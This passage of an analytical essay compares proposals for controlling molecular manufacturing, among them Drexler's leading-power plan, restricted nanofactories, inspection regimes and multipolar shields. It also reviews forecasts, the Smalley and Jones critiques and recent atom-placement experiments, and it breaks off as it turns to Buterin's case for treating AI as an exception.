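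Sabotage would probably be a weaker threat against molecular manufacturing than against AI. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the fact that leading AI projects need huge, hot data centres that are hard to hide. A laboratory building the first fabricator might look like any other chemistry laboratory, and the first nanofactory might fit on a desk. Rivals might notice nothing until the factories started using a huge amount of power. By then, the leader could have sent copies of the factory and its design files to many other places, and a saboteur would have to find them all.

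## What did the writers propose, and would it have concentrated power too?

Most writers who warned about molecular manufacturing also proposed ways to make it safer. Their proposals differ mainly in who would control the factories that could build anything, and who could stop them from abusing that control. Several writers hoped to prevent a hostile monopoly by creating a friendly one first, and Drexler admitted that this would mean an enormous concentration of power.

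### Drexler's trusted leader

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler rejected most of the obvious policies. If the democracies banned the research at home, a more repressive state would take the lead. A worldwide ban would have no obvious place to draw the line, because ordinary biochemistry leads to molecular manufacturing in small steps. Inspectors could also never be sure that no laboratory was close to a breakthrough. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying countries armed with nuclear weapons. A secret national programme might provoke an attack if rivals learned of it. Drexler did not trust a balance of power either, because "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

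Drexler wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead and use it to gain time. At first they would release only limited assemblers, which would make a fixed range of products and copy themselves a set number of times or not at all. People could have cheap houses, cars and computers, but they could not reprogram the machines to make weapons.

Scientists would still need assemblers they could program freely, so Drexler imagined a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb that plugged into a computer. Its workspace, no wider than a human hair, would hold millions of assemblers. If anyone tried to break in, sensors would set off a tiny charge that burned everything inside. Researchers could get information out, but no machines. The chapter on safety in *Unbounding the Future* compares a centimetre of wall around such small devices to a wall kilometres thick around a person.

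The sealed laboratory would be better at containing machines than knowledge, because someone could test a dangerous replicator inside and leave with a working design. Limited assemblers could not build it, but a rival's unrestricted assemblers could, so free experiment would be safe only as long as the leading force kept unrestricted assemblers away from everyone else.

Drexler suggested that the leader also destroy the records of how it had made its first assemblers. He expected all these measures only to delay rivals. Policing on a totalitarian scale might stop them for good, but he thought that would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

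Drexler's long-term answer was the active shield, an automated defence that would find and destroy dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would develop shields by pitting them against threats inside sealed laboratories, and later test the best ones in space. Drexler argued that immune systems and police forces often succeed because defenders know the territory and can draw on the resources of a whole body or society, though he acknowledged that they also often fail.

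The case for shields depends on the leader having already dominated everyone else. Drexler thought the outcome of an open arms race would be hard to predict, so he expected the leading force to stop its opponents from catching up. Its shields would then have to withstand only what attackers could gather in secret, not the output of half a continent.

Drexler wrote that people would have to cope with "a concentration of power greater than any in history". He hoped to restrain it with representative government, courts, free speech and public scrutiny. He pointed out that democratic governments could already destroy continents and imprison their citizens, and that people lived with this because those governments were fairly stable. This comparison leaves out his own warning that a state with assemblers and advanced AI could do without most of its people. Courts and elections would have to restrain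 such a state even though it no longer needed its citizens.

Foreigners would have even less protection, since they could not vote the leader out. Drexler suggested open institutions, an invitation to the Soviet Union to take part, and a promise not to threaten any government's control of its own territory. That promise is hard to reconcile with stopping opponents from catching up, because they would do their research on their own territory.

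His better idea for reassuring them was to build defences that nobody commanded. His example was a system of satellites that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and could not tell which side had launched them. Other countries could inspect the designs and production without learning how to copy everything. But anyone able to change the software later might turn the system into a weapon, so the inspections would have to continue indefinitely.

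### Getting the defences first

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended what he called differential technological development, in which governments would try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For molecular manufacturing, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers had the means to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, later built a programme on a similar preference for defence.

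Attack is probably easier than defense. Drexler argued that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than systems able to stop them all, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. Bostrom agreed, and expected a period of vulnerability between the first destructive machines and the first reliable shield.

A simple calculation shows what the leader would need. Suppose it takes D years to develop a shield once the leader has assemblers, and a rival gets assemblers L years after the leader and then needs A years to develop an attack. The shield is ready in time only if

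D < L + A.

If the shield takes 20 years, the attack takes one year and the lead is two years, the shield is 17 years late. If AI made everyone's engineering ten times faster, the shield would take two years and the attack about five weeks, so a two-year lead would be just enough. But the rival would probably use the same AI to get assemblers sooner. If that cut the lead to ten weeks, the shield would be more than a year and a half late.

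Drexler's solution was a leader whose automated engineers could do a million years of human design work in one year. This speed helps only if the leader alone has such engineers and the shield does not depend on slow real-world tests. An attacker could also start early, because designs for a replicator might be finished, and even published, before anyone had an assembler to build it.

Bostrom accepted that somebody might have to enforce the right order of development. He imagined a leading laboratory that had just built an assembler, with others close behind and no reliable defence in sight. Countries would have to restrict the use of assemblers until defences were ready. If some refused, and diplomacy and sanctions failed, he thought a powerful state or coalition might have to use force. So even a policy of developing defences first may require one group to hold the dangerous technology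 and keep it from everybody else.

### Restricted factories for everyone

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology hoped to separate control of the factories from access to what they made. Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, proposed a nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven that anybody could own but that would build only approved products. It would need permission from a central controller before each job and would check that the design carried the right cryptographic signature. If someone disconnected it from the network, it would permanently disable itself. The controller would track each factory's location and could remotely switch off every factory of a given model if somebody found a flaw.

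Owners could still invent things by designing with blocks a thousand atoms wide. A block could hold a small motor or computer but would be too large to do the chemistry that a new fabricator requires. Software could approve simple products, and experts would examine the more powerful ones.

Phoenix and Treder wanted these factories to spread widely because a second development project would be much easier than the first, and much more dangerous. If people already had cheap goods, fewer would have a reason to start another project. The plan depends partly on this claim, and the history of nuclear power gives it mixed support. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. Most accepted and kept their promise, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Cheap goods would reduce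 the commercial motive for a rival programme more than the military one.

The locks would also have to be extremely reliable, because one unrestricted factory could make others. If people owned 100 million restricted factories, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of being unlocked each year, the chance of at least one being unlocked would be about 10 percent each year and 63 percent over ten years. Phoenix and Treder thought engineers could make the controls "virtually unbreakable", and they cited smart cards, mobile phones and the then-upcoming copy protection for digital music and films. Hackers have since broken many such systems.

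Even if the locks held, the central controller would have immense power, because it could cut off a family, a company or a whole country from the source of most of its goods. Vandermolen saw this as an advantage because the controller could use the factories as leverage against governments that started their own programmes or neglected their citizens. In an endnote, he mentioned a darker version from Joe Haldeman's 1997 novel *Forever Peace*, in which the United States and its allies use access to such machines against poorer countries.

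Vandermolen also considered making the factories depend on a raw material with a special additive, which the controller could ration. He pointed out that this material might become as valuable as oil, which would defeat the purpose of giving the factories away.

### Which country, or all of them?

The Center wanted a single worldwide programme, and someone would have to build the first factory before any competitor did. Vandermolen described this plan as a closely guarded crash effort, asked who should run it, and compared it with leaving the technology alone or banning it.

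| Option | Who would hold unrestricted factories | Vandermolen's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| American primacy | The United States | A programme using scientists from many countries might finish first, and a sole American monopoly would cause resentment |
| International control | An international organization | Negotiations would take years, and secrets would be very hard to keep |
| No control | Any government or company that succeeded | Several successes could lead to an arms race |
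| A ban | Anyone who broke it | Nobody could verify it, and countries that obeyed would have no defence |

He chose international control. He argued that doing nothing would be like giving every country a nuclear reactor and assuming that none would make a bomb. He also argued against a ban, because poor countries would want the technology for clean water, housing and electricity, so very few would have a reason to obey.

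Bill Joy had praised the United States for giving up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and saw this as a model for giving up molecular manufacturing. Later history supports Vandermolen, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors to catch it.

International control has a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that a United Nations authority own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Vandermolen wanted negotiations on molecular manufacturing to start as soon as possible. An early start would help because no country would yet have a monopoly to give up.

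An international organization might not share power widely. A few large countries might control its votes, its staff or the site of its laboratory. Its members would also have to trust one another with a secret that could let any of them build an unrestricted factory at home. That secret would be harder to protect as more countries took part as real partners.

### Limiting weapons by inspection

Gubrud put more weight on restraining armies than on controlling factories. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that states could do a great deal to control weapons made with assemblers if they really wanted to, even though people find it easy to dismiss a complete ban as impractical and impossible to verify. He thought states could verify a promise not to build huge numbers of weapons, or the plants to make them, by agreeing to host one another's monitoring equipment.

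Gubrud thought states should agree on this while at peace, since a serious crisis would tempt them to withdraw. But arms control has no natural supporters except a public afraid of war, and people fear war least when agreement is easiest. His first choice for a new treaty was a ban on weapons in orbit and on ground-based weapons aimed at satellites. He also wanted governments to settle who owned the resources of the sea and space before anyone could exploit them cheaply. He wanted nuclear disarmament to continue, even though he thought nuclear weapons might help keep the early years stable.

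He saw no way to avoid war in the long run except an integrated security system that was "in effect a single global regime". He recognized that a world government might become a tyranny, and hoped that countries could instead agree on common laws while keeping their own laws and customs at home. The paper gives few details about who would command the system's forces or how a member could resist an unjust order.

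Altmann, the Dortmund physicist, favoured preventive arms control, which means limiting a weapon before armies acquire it. He left molecular manufacturing out of most of his 2005 study and recommended limits on nearer-term applications of nanotechnology, including bans on almost all mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, on scattered sensors smaller than a few centimetres, and on weapons in space. He also wanted to ban armed autonomous systems or, failing that, to require that a person decide when to fire. He was not persuaded by Howard's proposal for an "Inner Space Treaty" modelled on the Outer Space Treaty.

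Altmann also tried to work out which countries had the most to give up. The United States spent $243 million on military nanotechnology research in 2003. Few other governments published figures, so he estimated theirs from limited information. Britain had spent about €2.1 million in 2001. He guessed $2 million for Russia and $1 million for China by assuming that they spent about the same small share of their military research budgets on nanotechnology as Britain and France did. He put the total for the rest of the world at $30 million to $40 million, which would mean that the United States spent six to eight times as much as all other countries combined. To allow for error, he widened that range to four to ten times.

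The money went to ordinary nanotechnology, but the figures explain why Altmann addressed his argument to Washington. The leading country would influence what others built, and he argued that limits were in its own interest because opponents or terrorists might later use the same weapons against it.

Both men expected that inspection would have to become very intrusive, because a secret set of factories could grow by repeated doubling. Altmann wrote that preventing misuse in the long term would require "very intense inspection rights" and criminal law that applied across borders. The table gives the time from when inspectors could first detect a secret set of factories to when it reached a million tonnes.

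| Smallest set of factories inspectors can find | Warning if factories double every 10 hours | Warning if they double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 4 days | 30 days |
| 1 tonne | 8 days | 60 days |
| 1 kilogram | 12 days | 90 days |

Inspectors would have to find something a thousand times smaller to gain another ten doublings of warning. They could find a thousand tonnes by looking for power lines and waste heat, but to find a kilogram they would have to search homes. If the whole industrial system doubled only every few days, treaty partners might manage with the easier kind of inspection, because it would give them a month, which is long enough to confront a cheat and start arming. If the system doubled every ten hours, even searching every home would give them less than two weeks.

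### Who would watch the inspectors?

A later proposal is meant to keep the surveillance without giving anyone control of it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* recommends "multipolar" active shields. Many parties would run these shields, which would watch one another as well as the public. If one part attacked without cause, the others would together have enough force to stop it. The rules and designs would be public, and all parties would switch on their shields at the same time.

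To protect privacy, sensors would encrypt their data so that nobody could read it unless it matched signs of danger agreed in advance. The chapter cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals only whether a bag contains explosives. Cryptographers already have methods for computing with encrypted data, but applying them to a world full of microscopic sensors would be a very large step. The monitors could see if one of them used force, but they would have trouble catching one that secretly leaked private data, since the leak might leave no visible sign.

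Mutual policing also has to work quickly. Suppose ten parties hold equal forces and one begins to build in secret. The other nine together start with nine times its forces, but it will match them after a little more than three doublings. That takes about 32 hours if its forces double every ten hours, or about nine and a half days if they double every three days. The others would need to detect the build-up, agree on what it meant and act before then.

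The Foresight Institute chapter concedes that moving to such a system might start a war, because whoever switched on a shield first could gain a decisive advantage. The United States and China would both have to give up considerable military power. The chapter offers "no simple answer" and acknowledges the fear that "an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". It argues for trying anyway, on the grounds that surveillance and robotic enforcement are coming regardless and would otherwise have even fewer internal controls.

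Critics of shields have struggled to propose anything better. In Nanotechnology Now (2004), the novelist John Robert Marlow described Drexler's version as "seemingly suicidal" and called his own alternative insane in its own way.

### The case for lighter regulation

Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, doubted that strict control would make anyone safer. In *Forward to the Future* (2002), a paper for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank, he compared a ban, restriction to military use, and modest regulation combined with open civilian research. He preferred the last and emphasized self-regulation and a responsible professional culture. His model was genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s, agreed on safety rules and then relaxed many of them as they gained experience.

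Phoenix and Treder took two points from Reynolds's paper: some restriction would probably be necessary, but too much would encourage people to develop the technology in secret. They thought their restricted factory avoided this trade-off, because it would tightly control manufacturing while still giving people generous access to products. Reynolds's approach would not need their central controller. If many companies and universities understood the technology, no single government could easily monopolize it, and more people would be able to work on defences.

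Reynolds and Neil Jacobstein also produced the 2004 version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines for developers. According to Vandermolen, the guidelines recommend avoiding replicators, or at least designing them so that they cannot operate in a natural environment. Forrest, an earlier writer whom Freitas and Merkle quote, had likewise hoped that safe designs and tests could become standards "by consensus of interested parties".

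Such rules are well suited to preventing accidents, because the people who follow them do not want accidents either. They offer much less protection against a government that wants weapons. Open research would make one state less likely to get far ahead, but it would also help several states reach the technology at about the same time, which is how Gubrud expected the most dangerous arms race to begin. Reynolds's approach therefore looks best if factories grow slowly or defence turns out to be easy. Otherwise, governments would probably demand much stricter controls after the first serious scare, and would have to design them in a hurry.

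## How have the forecasts held up?

No government has had to choose among these proposals, because there is still no nanofactory to control. The early warnings claimed that molecular manufacturing was possible, would come soon, and would be militarily decisive. Recent experiments have made it somewhat more believable that the technology is possible. Most of the early dates have passed without the technology arriving, and nothing has yet tested whether it would be decisive.

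### The dated predictions

Drexler avoided firm dates at first. He and his co-authors called the timetable unpredictable in a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*. In 1994, according to a later Foresight Institute article, he suggested that people hoping for the benefits plan on 20 years and that people worried a competitor might get there first plan on only 10. He called both figures conservative because each guarded against a different mistake. They were closer to advice than to forecasts, so they count only mildly against him.

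Phoenix was more definite in his 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists. He had "very little doubt" that somebody would develop molecular manufacturing within three decades, and thought it might take only ten years. He also wrote that developing it would "surely become a priority within a few years".

| Forecast | Date implied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1994: allow 10 years if worried about competitors | 2004 | No nanofactory |
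| Drexler, 1994: allow 20 years for the benefits | 2014 | No nanofactory |
| Phoenix, 2003: a priority within a few years | About 2008 | No focused programme even by 2015 |
| Phoenix, 2003: possibly within ten years | 2013 | No nanofactory |
| Freitas and Merkle, 2004: an assembler plausible in one to two decades | 2014 to 2024 | No assembler |
| Phoenix, 2003: almost certainly within three decades | 2033 | Still open |

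The forecasts were most clearly wrong about what governments would do. The US budget for 2015 included more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing. Phoenix had argued that no country could safely let a competitor control the technology. Governments either had not heard this argument or did not believe it. Gubrud's forecast held up better, because he expected no race until assemblers seemed achievable with about five years of effort.

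Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Nobody has made that investment, so nobody can check their estimate. Defenders of the early dates can say that those dates also assumed serious funding, but Phoenix had predicted that the funding would come. He thought the commercial and military value was so obvious that somebody would pay for the work.

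The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology went quiet before most of the dates its founders had forecast. One of its last big projects, announced in ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, was a set of eight fictional scenarios covering the next 15 years. The Center stressed in *Nano Tomorrows* that these were not predictions, and it titled one of them "A Goal Postponed". Open Philanthropy could find no figures for the Center's 2013 revenue or assets, though Phoenix still had the title of director of research. A June 2020 archived copy of the web page for Phoenix (2005), *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, still advertises the scenarios as new. By 2022 Ben Snodin, in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, knew of no recent work by the Center.

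The argument for domination is about what a state could do if it had factories that doubled in days. It does not depend on when, or whether, such factories arrive, so a missed date does not refute it. The arithmetic of head starts does not depend on anyone's opinion about 2013 either.

The missed dates are a reason to trust the forecasters' judgement less. Suppose that in 2003 a reader trusted Phoenix and a sceptic equally. Phoenix's "very little doubt" might mean a 95 percent chance of a nanofactory by 2033, spread evenly over the thirty years, or about 73 percent by now. Suppose the sceptic gave a 2 percent chance by now and 3 percent by 2033. Since there is no nanofactory, the reader's trust in Phoenix falls from 50 percent to about 22 percent under Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence). If there is still none in 2033, it will fall to about 5 percent.

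The optimism of these dates matters for the military argument because the same people estimated how hard the rest of the engineering would be. Phoenix's belief that a nanofactory could follow the first fabricator within months and the hope that most parts would work with little debugging both came from the same optimism as his dates. Discounting the dates is therefore also a reason to expect slower doubling and a longer wait between the first fabricator and the first useful factory.

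### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley raised what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. A chemical reaction involves many atoms near the one that moves. To control them all, an assembler would need many tiny manipulators, and because manipulators are made of atoms too, there would not be enough room for them. The atoms would also stick to the manipulators and might not come off in the right place.

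Drexler and several colleagues replied that an assembler's tool would carry a reactive molecule chemically bonded to its tip and press it against the workpiece, rather than grip individual atoms with fingers. If the molecule bonded more strongly to the workpiece than to the tip, it would stay behind when the tool pulled away. Enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules without controlling every atom nearby.

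Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley pointed out that enzymes work in water, and that living things cannot make steel, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley insisted that simply pushing two molecules together would not make them react as the designer wished.

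Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the letters had settled the matter. But Smalley's last point was the most useful, because an experiment could test it.

### Jones's physical criticisms

The physicist Richard Jones made a different criticism in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). He thought Drexler had scaled down ordinary engineering to a size at which different forces matter. In water, a tiny submarine would struggle against viscosity, water molecules would constantly knock it about (Brownian motion), and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched. Living cells use these effects. Their proteins assemble themselves as random motion brings the parts together, and work by changing shape. A speaker in *NanoDebate* (2005) likewise said that biological machines look mechanical in simulations but work on a different principle.

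A sealed factory running in a vacuum would avoid the problem of viscosity. It would not avoid heat, which makes every part vibrate. For a part that behaves like a spring of stiffness s at temperature T, the typical size of the vibration is

σ = √(kT / s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would wander by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon-carbon bond. An arm a hundred times stiffer would wander by only 0.02 nanometres, which is why Drexler wanted to build with diamond-like materials. Cooling the softer arm to 4 degrees above absolute zero would help about as much.

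Jones did not think Drexler's approach broke any physical law, but he thought precise fits would be very hard to achieve and sliding surfaces might stick or rub too much. He judged the approach "the least likely to deliver results" of the routes to nanoscale machines, and expected more from borrowing or copying the machinery of cells. Drexler also favours starting with biological molecules, but he expects to use them to build stiffer machines later. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out.

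### What the National Academies concluded

The US Congress asked the National Academies for a review, which appeared in 2006. Phoenix had given the review committee an early version of his 2005 paper. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee spent four pages on the subject and identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it did not accept them as a reliable guide to future factories. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems might eventually reach, and it recommended funding experiments.

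Speed and error rates also matter most to the military forecasts. If they are unpredictable, nobody can say whether a factory would take hours or months to double, or whether it could double at all. A Royal Society report was more dismissive and found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature, but it discussed them on only two pages and relied on a handful of sources.

### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

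The experiments closest to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers, and the Canadian government has paid for part of the work.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. Researchers have used such tips to move atoms since 1989, but they seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, instead put a flat silicon crystal on the moving probe and scattered tall, three-legged molecules on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the crystal and can also react with it. By bringing a molecule close to a chosen hydrogen atom on the crystal, with no voltage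 applied, they removed that atom in 27 of 28 trials.

Removing atoms is easier than building with them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same molecules to add carbon, two atoms at a time. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to leave a reactive spot. Then they lined up a molecule carrying a pair of carbon atoms, pushed it closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres until it bonded, and pulled it away, leaving the carbon on the silicon. They made an X from nine pairs and, in other trials, added a second pair to the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

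Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 percent, depending on the step. Making two four-atom chains side by side takes four transfers, and at the reported rates all four would succeed about 70 percent of the time.

These results show that Smalley's last objection was too sweeping. A simple movement along one line produced the intended reaction, and the tool released the carbon. But this success depended heavily on how the surface had been prepared. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. As a result, they could complete only about five steps in a row when trying to build a particular structure.

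They then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which made the tool hold its own carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 at 77 degrees above. Smalley was right that stickiness was a problem, but chemists could change how sticky the tool was by redesigning it.

### DNA, proteins and AI-assisted design

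Other laboratories build with biological molecules that assemble themselves. In 2010 chemists working with Nadrian Seeman at New York University made a small DNA "assembly line", in which a DNA walker collected gold particles from stations that either released their cargo or held it. In 2018 researchers in Munich made a DNA arm that electric fields could move to a chosen position within milliseconds. In 2022 David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed proteins that fit together as axles and rotors, although nothing drove them in a chosen direction. These devices can move or hold things, but none makes a copy of itself or builds a range of strong materials. Snodin noted in 2022 that nobody had yet taken what may be the first step on Drexler's preferred route, using large protein structures to place molecules under programmed control.

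AI has made designing such molecules much easier. Programs such as AlphaFold predict the shape of a protein from its sequence, and others design proteins that do not exist in nature. Getting enormous numbers of them to assemble into a useful object is a separate problem. Ivan Jayapurna runs a programme on it at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. He wrote in his *Universal Fabricators Programme Thesis* that AI had "effectively" solved protein folding but that assembly remained unsolved.

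The programme has £50 million and 11 teams, according to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*. The teams will use proteins as templates for optical fibres, lithium filters and magnets without rare-earth metals. Jayapurna set a minimum target of one gram, or ten metres of fibre, per month, with surfaces accurate to within 10 nanometres. Meeting that target would be valuable for industry, but 10 nanometres is about a hundred times coarser than the positioning Drexler has in mind. Despite its name, the programme is also not trying to build a universal or self-copying factory.

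### What a self-copying factory would still need

The table compares the best of these results with what a nanofactory would require.

| Step | Progress so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Put atoms in chosen places | 18 carbon atoms in a pattern on silicon | Millions of atoms in a solid, stiff part |
| Work at ordinary temperatures | Carbon placed at 4 degrees above absolute zero, silicon removed at 77 | Reliable building near room temperature |
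| Supply the tools | Chemists make the tool molecules, and each transfer uses one up | Machines that recharge or replace their own tools |
| Shrink the machinery | A laboratory microscope does the positioning | A fabricator small enough to use by the trillion |
| Copy the fabricator | Nothing yet | A fabricator that builds another |
| Make large products | Designs on paper | Joining, power, cooling and purified feedstock in one system |

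The speed these designs call for is also a long way off. Merkle's assembler design, the starting point for Phoenix's nanofactory study, would place a billion atoms in 28 hours, or about 10,000 a second. A microscope that placed one pair of carbon atoms a minute would need about 950 years to place a billion. Many microscopes could work side by side, but ordinary industry would have to build each one.

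Errors would add up as well. At 97 percent reliability per step, 100 steps would all succeed only about 5 percent of the time. For an even chance of completing a billion steps without a mistake, the error rate per step would have to be below one in a billion. A practical design would tolerate some mistakes and correct others. Blue and colleagues made a small start on correction when they found stray silicon atoms on the surface and removed them.

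### Estimates from 2015 and 2022

In 2015, after interviewing five people, Open Philanthropy found no consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Drexler and Phoenix gave the shortest timetables. The other three (Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone) expected anything powerful enough to transform society or pose serious risks to take longer. Drexler blamed slow progress on misunderstandings about feasibility, while Jones thought the science was simply hard. The review's author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler and acknowledged relying heavily on his perspective.

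The people interviewed thought that a sudden advance was very unlikely to surprise a careful observer, unless a government ran a secret project. Marblestone expected the underlying technologies to develop openly, according to interview notes from Open Philanthropy (2014). If these views are right, rivals would have years of warning before the first fabricator, but much less time once factories could copy themselves.

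Snodin made the most explicit estimate, a 4 to 5 percent chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040. To count as advanced, the machinery had to make a wide range of high-performance products for no more than $1,000 a kilogram and produce its own weight in three days or less. Snodin thought there was a 20 to 70 percent chance that such technology was feasible at all, and guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10 percent of the way in 35 years.

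Most of the 4 to 5 percent came from AI. Snodin gave a 16 percent chance that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution, would arrive by 2040. Multiplying this by a 50 percent chance that the technology was feasible and a 40 percent chance that it would then arrive in time gives

0.16 × 0.50 × 0.40 ≈ 3 percent.

The remaining 1 to 2 percent was for nanotechnology that arrived without such AI. Snodin called all these numbers unstable and suggested that readers substitute their own. AI has advanced very quickly since 2022. If the chance of transformative AI by 2040 were now 80 percent and the other figures stayed the same, this calculation would give 16 percent. Earlier AI would also leave more time for nanotechnology to follow, so the 40 percent might be too low. But faster design would still require slow experiments, and it could not help if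 the machines were impossible.

Snodin did not think scanning probes were the most promising approach, but thought that if technical progress proved much easier than it looked, unexpectedly fast advances with them were perhaps the most likely reason. The Canadian results are an advance of that kind, though still far from a factory. Few people are following such developments for their strategic effects. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* repeats Snodin's estimate that in 2022 there was the equivalent of about one person working on the subject full time.

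### Whether it would be decisive

In 2014, almost twenty years after Admiral Jeremiah's speech, Kosal wrote that the idea of nanotechnology producing weapons that would alter geopolitics "remains to be realized". This suggests that ordinary nanotechnology had not been decisive, despite the military spending that Altmann recorded. It is weak evidence about molecular manufacturing, because nobody had that technology.

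Some critics doubted that assemblers would be much better than conventional factories. Freitas and Merkle replied that people underrate products they have never seen, and their clearest example of what placing atoms precisely could improve was computers. Conventional chips have since achieved part of that improvement, so the leader in molecular manufacturing would have a smaller lead in weapons than writers in 2004 probably imagined. The argument for domination depends less on better products than on how fast assemblers could double their production capacity, which no conventional industry can match.

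Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, asked whether molecular manufacturing would do more good than harm. They added up its effects on wealth, the environment, military affairs, non-military surveillance, AI and space travel, plus a term for anything they had missed. They judged whether each effect was good or bad but did not quantify any.

They were more hopeful about the military consequences than Gubrud or Phoenix. They pointed out that only about ten countries had ever built nuclear weapons and only two had waged an open-ended nuclear arms race. Many states already prefer accurate weapons to hugely destructive ones. If molecular manufacturing made accurate conventional weapons cheap, nuclear powers might feel safe giving up their warheads. They also saw a danger that terrorists or reckless governments would acquire powerful arsenals. They tentatively expected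 the good to outweigh the bad, because few such groups want to cause global destruction and better surveillance might catch them.

Gubrud feared a race that, unlike the nuclear one, would be cheap to join and dangerous to join late, so the comparison with nuclear weapons does not answer his concern. Cheap, accurate weapons might also threaten a rival's nuclear forces, which would make the rival less willing to disarm. Nuclear states might find it easier to expand their arsenals. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include centrifuges for enriching uranium.

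Umbrello and Baum could not decide whether surveillance would be good or bad on balance. Governments could use tiny sensors to stop terrorists or to crush dissent, and citizens could use them to record abuses by the police. Umbrello and Baum counted the effect on AI as harmful, because faster computers might give people less time to make a rapidly improving AI safe. They thought the environmental benefits, especially cheap solar power and removing carbon dioxide from the air, might be the largest effect, so they suspected that the total effect was positive but reached no definite conclusion.

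Two of those effects now look smaller. Ordinary solar panels have become one of the cheapest sources of new electricity in much of the world, and AI has advanced rapidly without nanofactories. The total therefore depends more on the military effects. Umbrello and Baum did not examine how quickly factories could copy themselves or whether a state with a short lead would be tempted to strike first.

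## Does the argument about AI and concentrated power rest on the same premises?

AI became powerful before anyone built an assembler, so people who fear that one group could overpower everyone else now mostly expect that group to use AI. Some of them welcome almost every other new technology but make an exception for AI, partly because of this fear. If the same argument applies equally to mature molecular manufacturing, anyone who relies on that argument should be just as wary of nanofactories.

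### Buterin's exception for AI

Vitalik Buterin explained his version of the exception in a November 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for more enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm, pointing out that life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars look small on a chart of it. But he thought people should choose which technologies to speed up and be "uniquely careful" with AI.

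Buterin called his programme d/acc, for defensive accelerationism. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) gave the longer name "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The programme aims to speed up technologies that are better for protecting people than for attacking them, and favours those that work without a central authority. An air filter that removes viruses is a good example, because it protects everyone in the room regardless of who governs the country. Buterin also wants more secure software, better tools for spotting false claims, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make.

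He defended each part of the programme by describing what would happen without it. If attacking stays easy, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking power as a protector and never giving it up. If one authority runs the defences, it may itself become a threat. If a country simply slows down, others may cheat and get ahead.

Buterin would also slow AI down. He would first make people legally liable for the harm it does, including the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The same signatures would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

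### How much of the exception is about power

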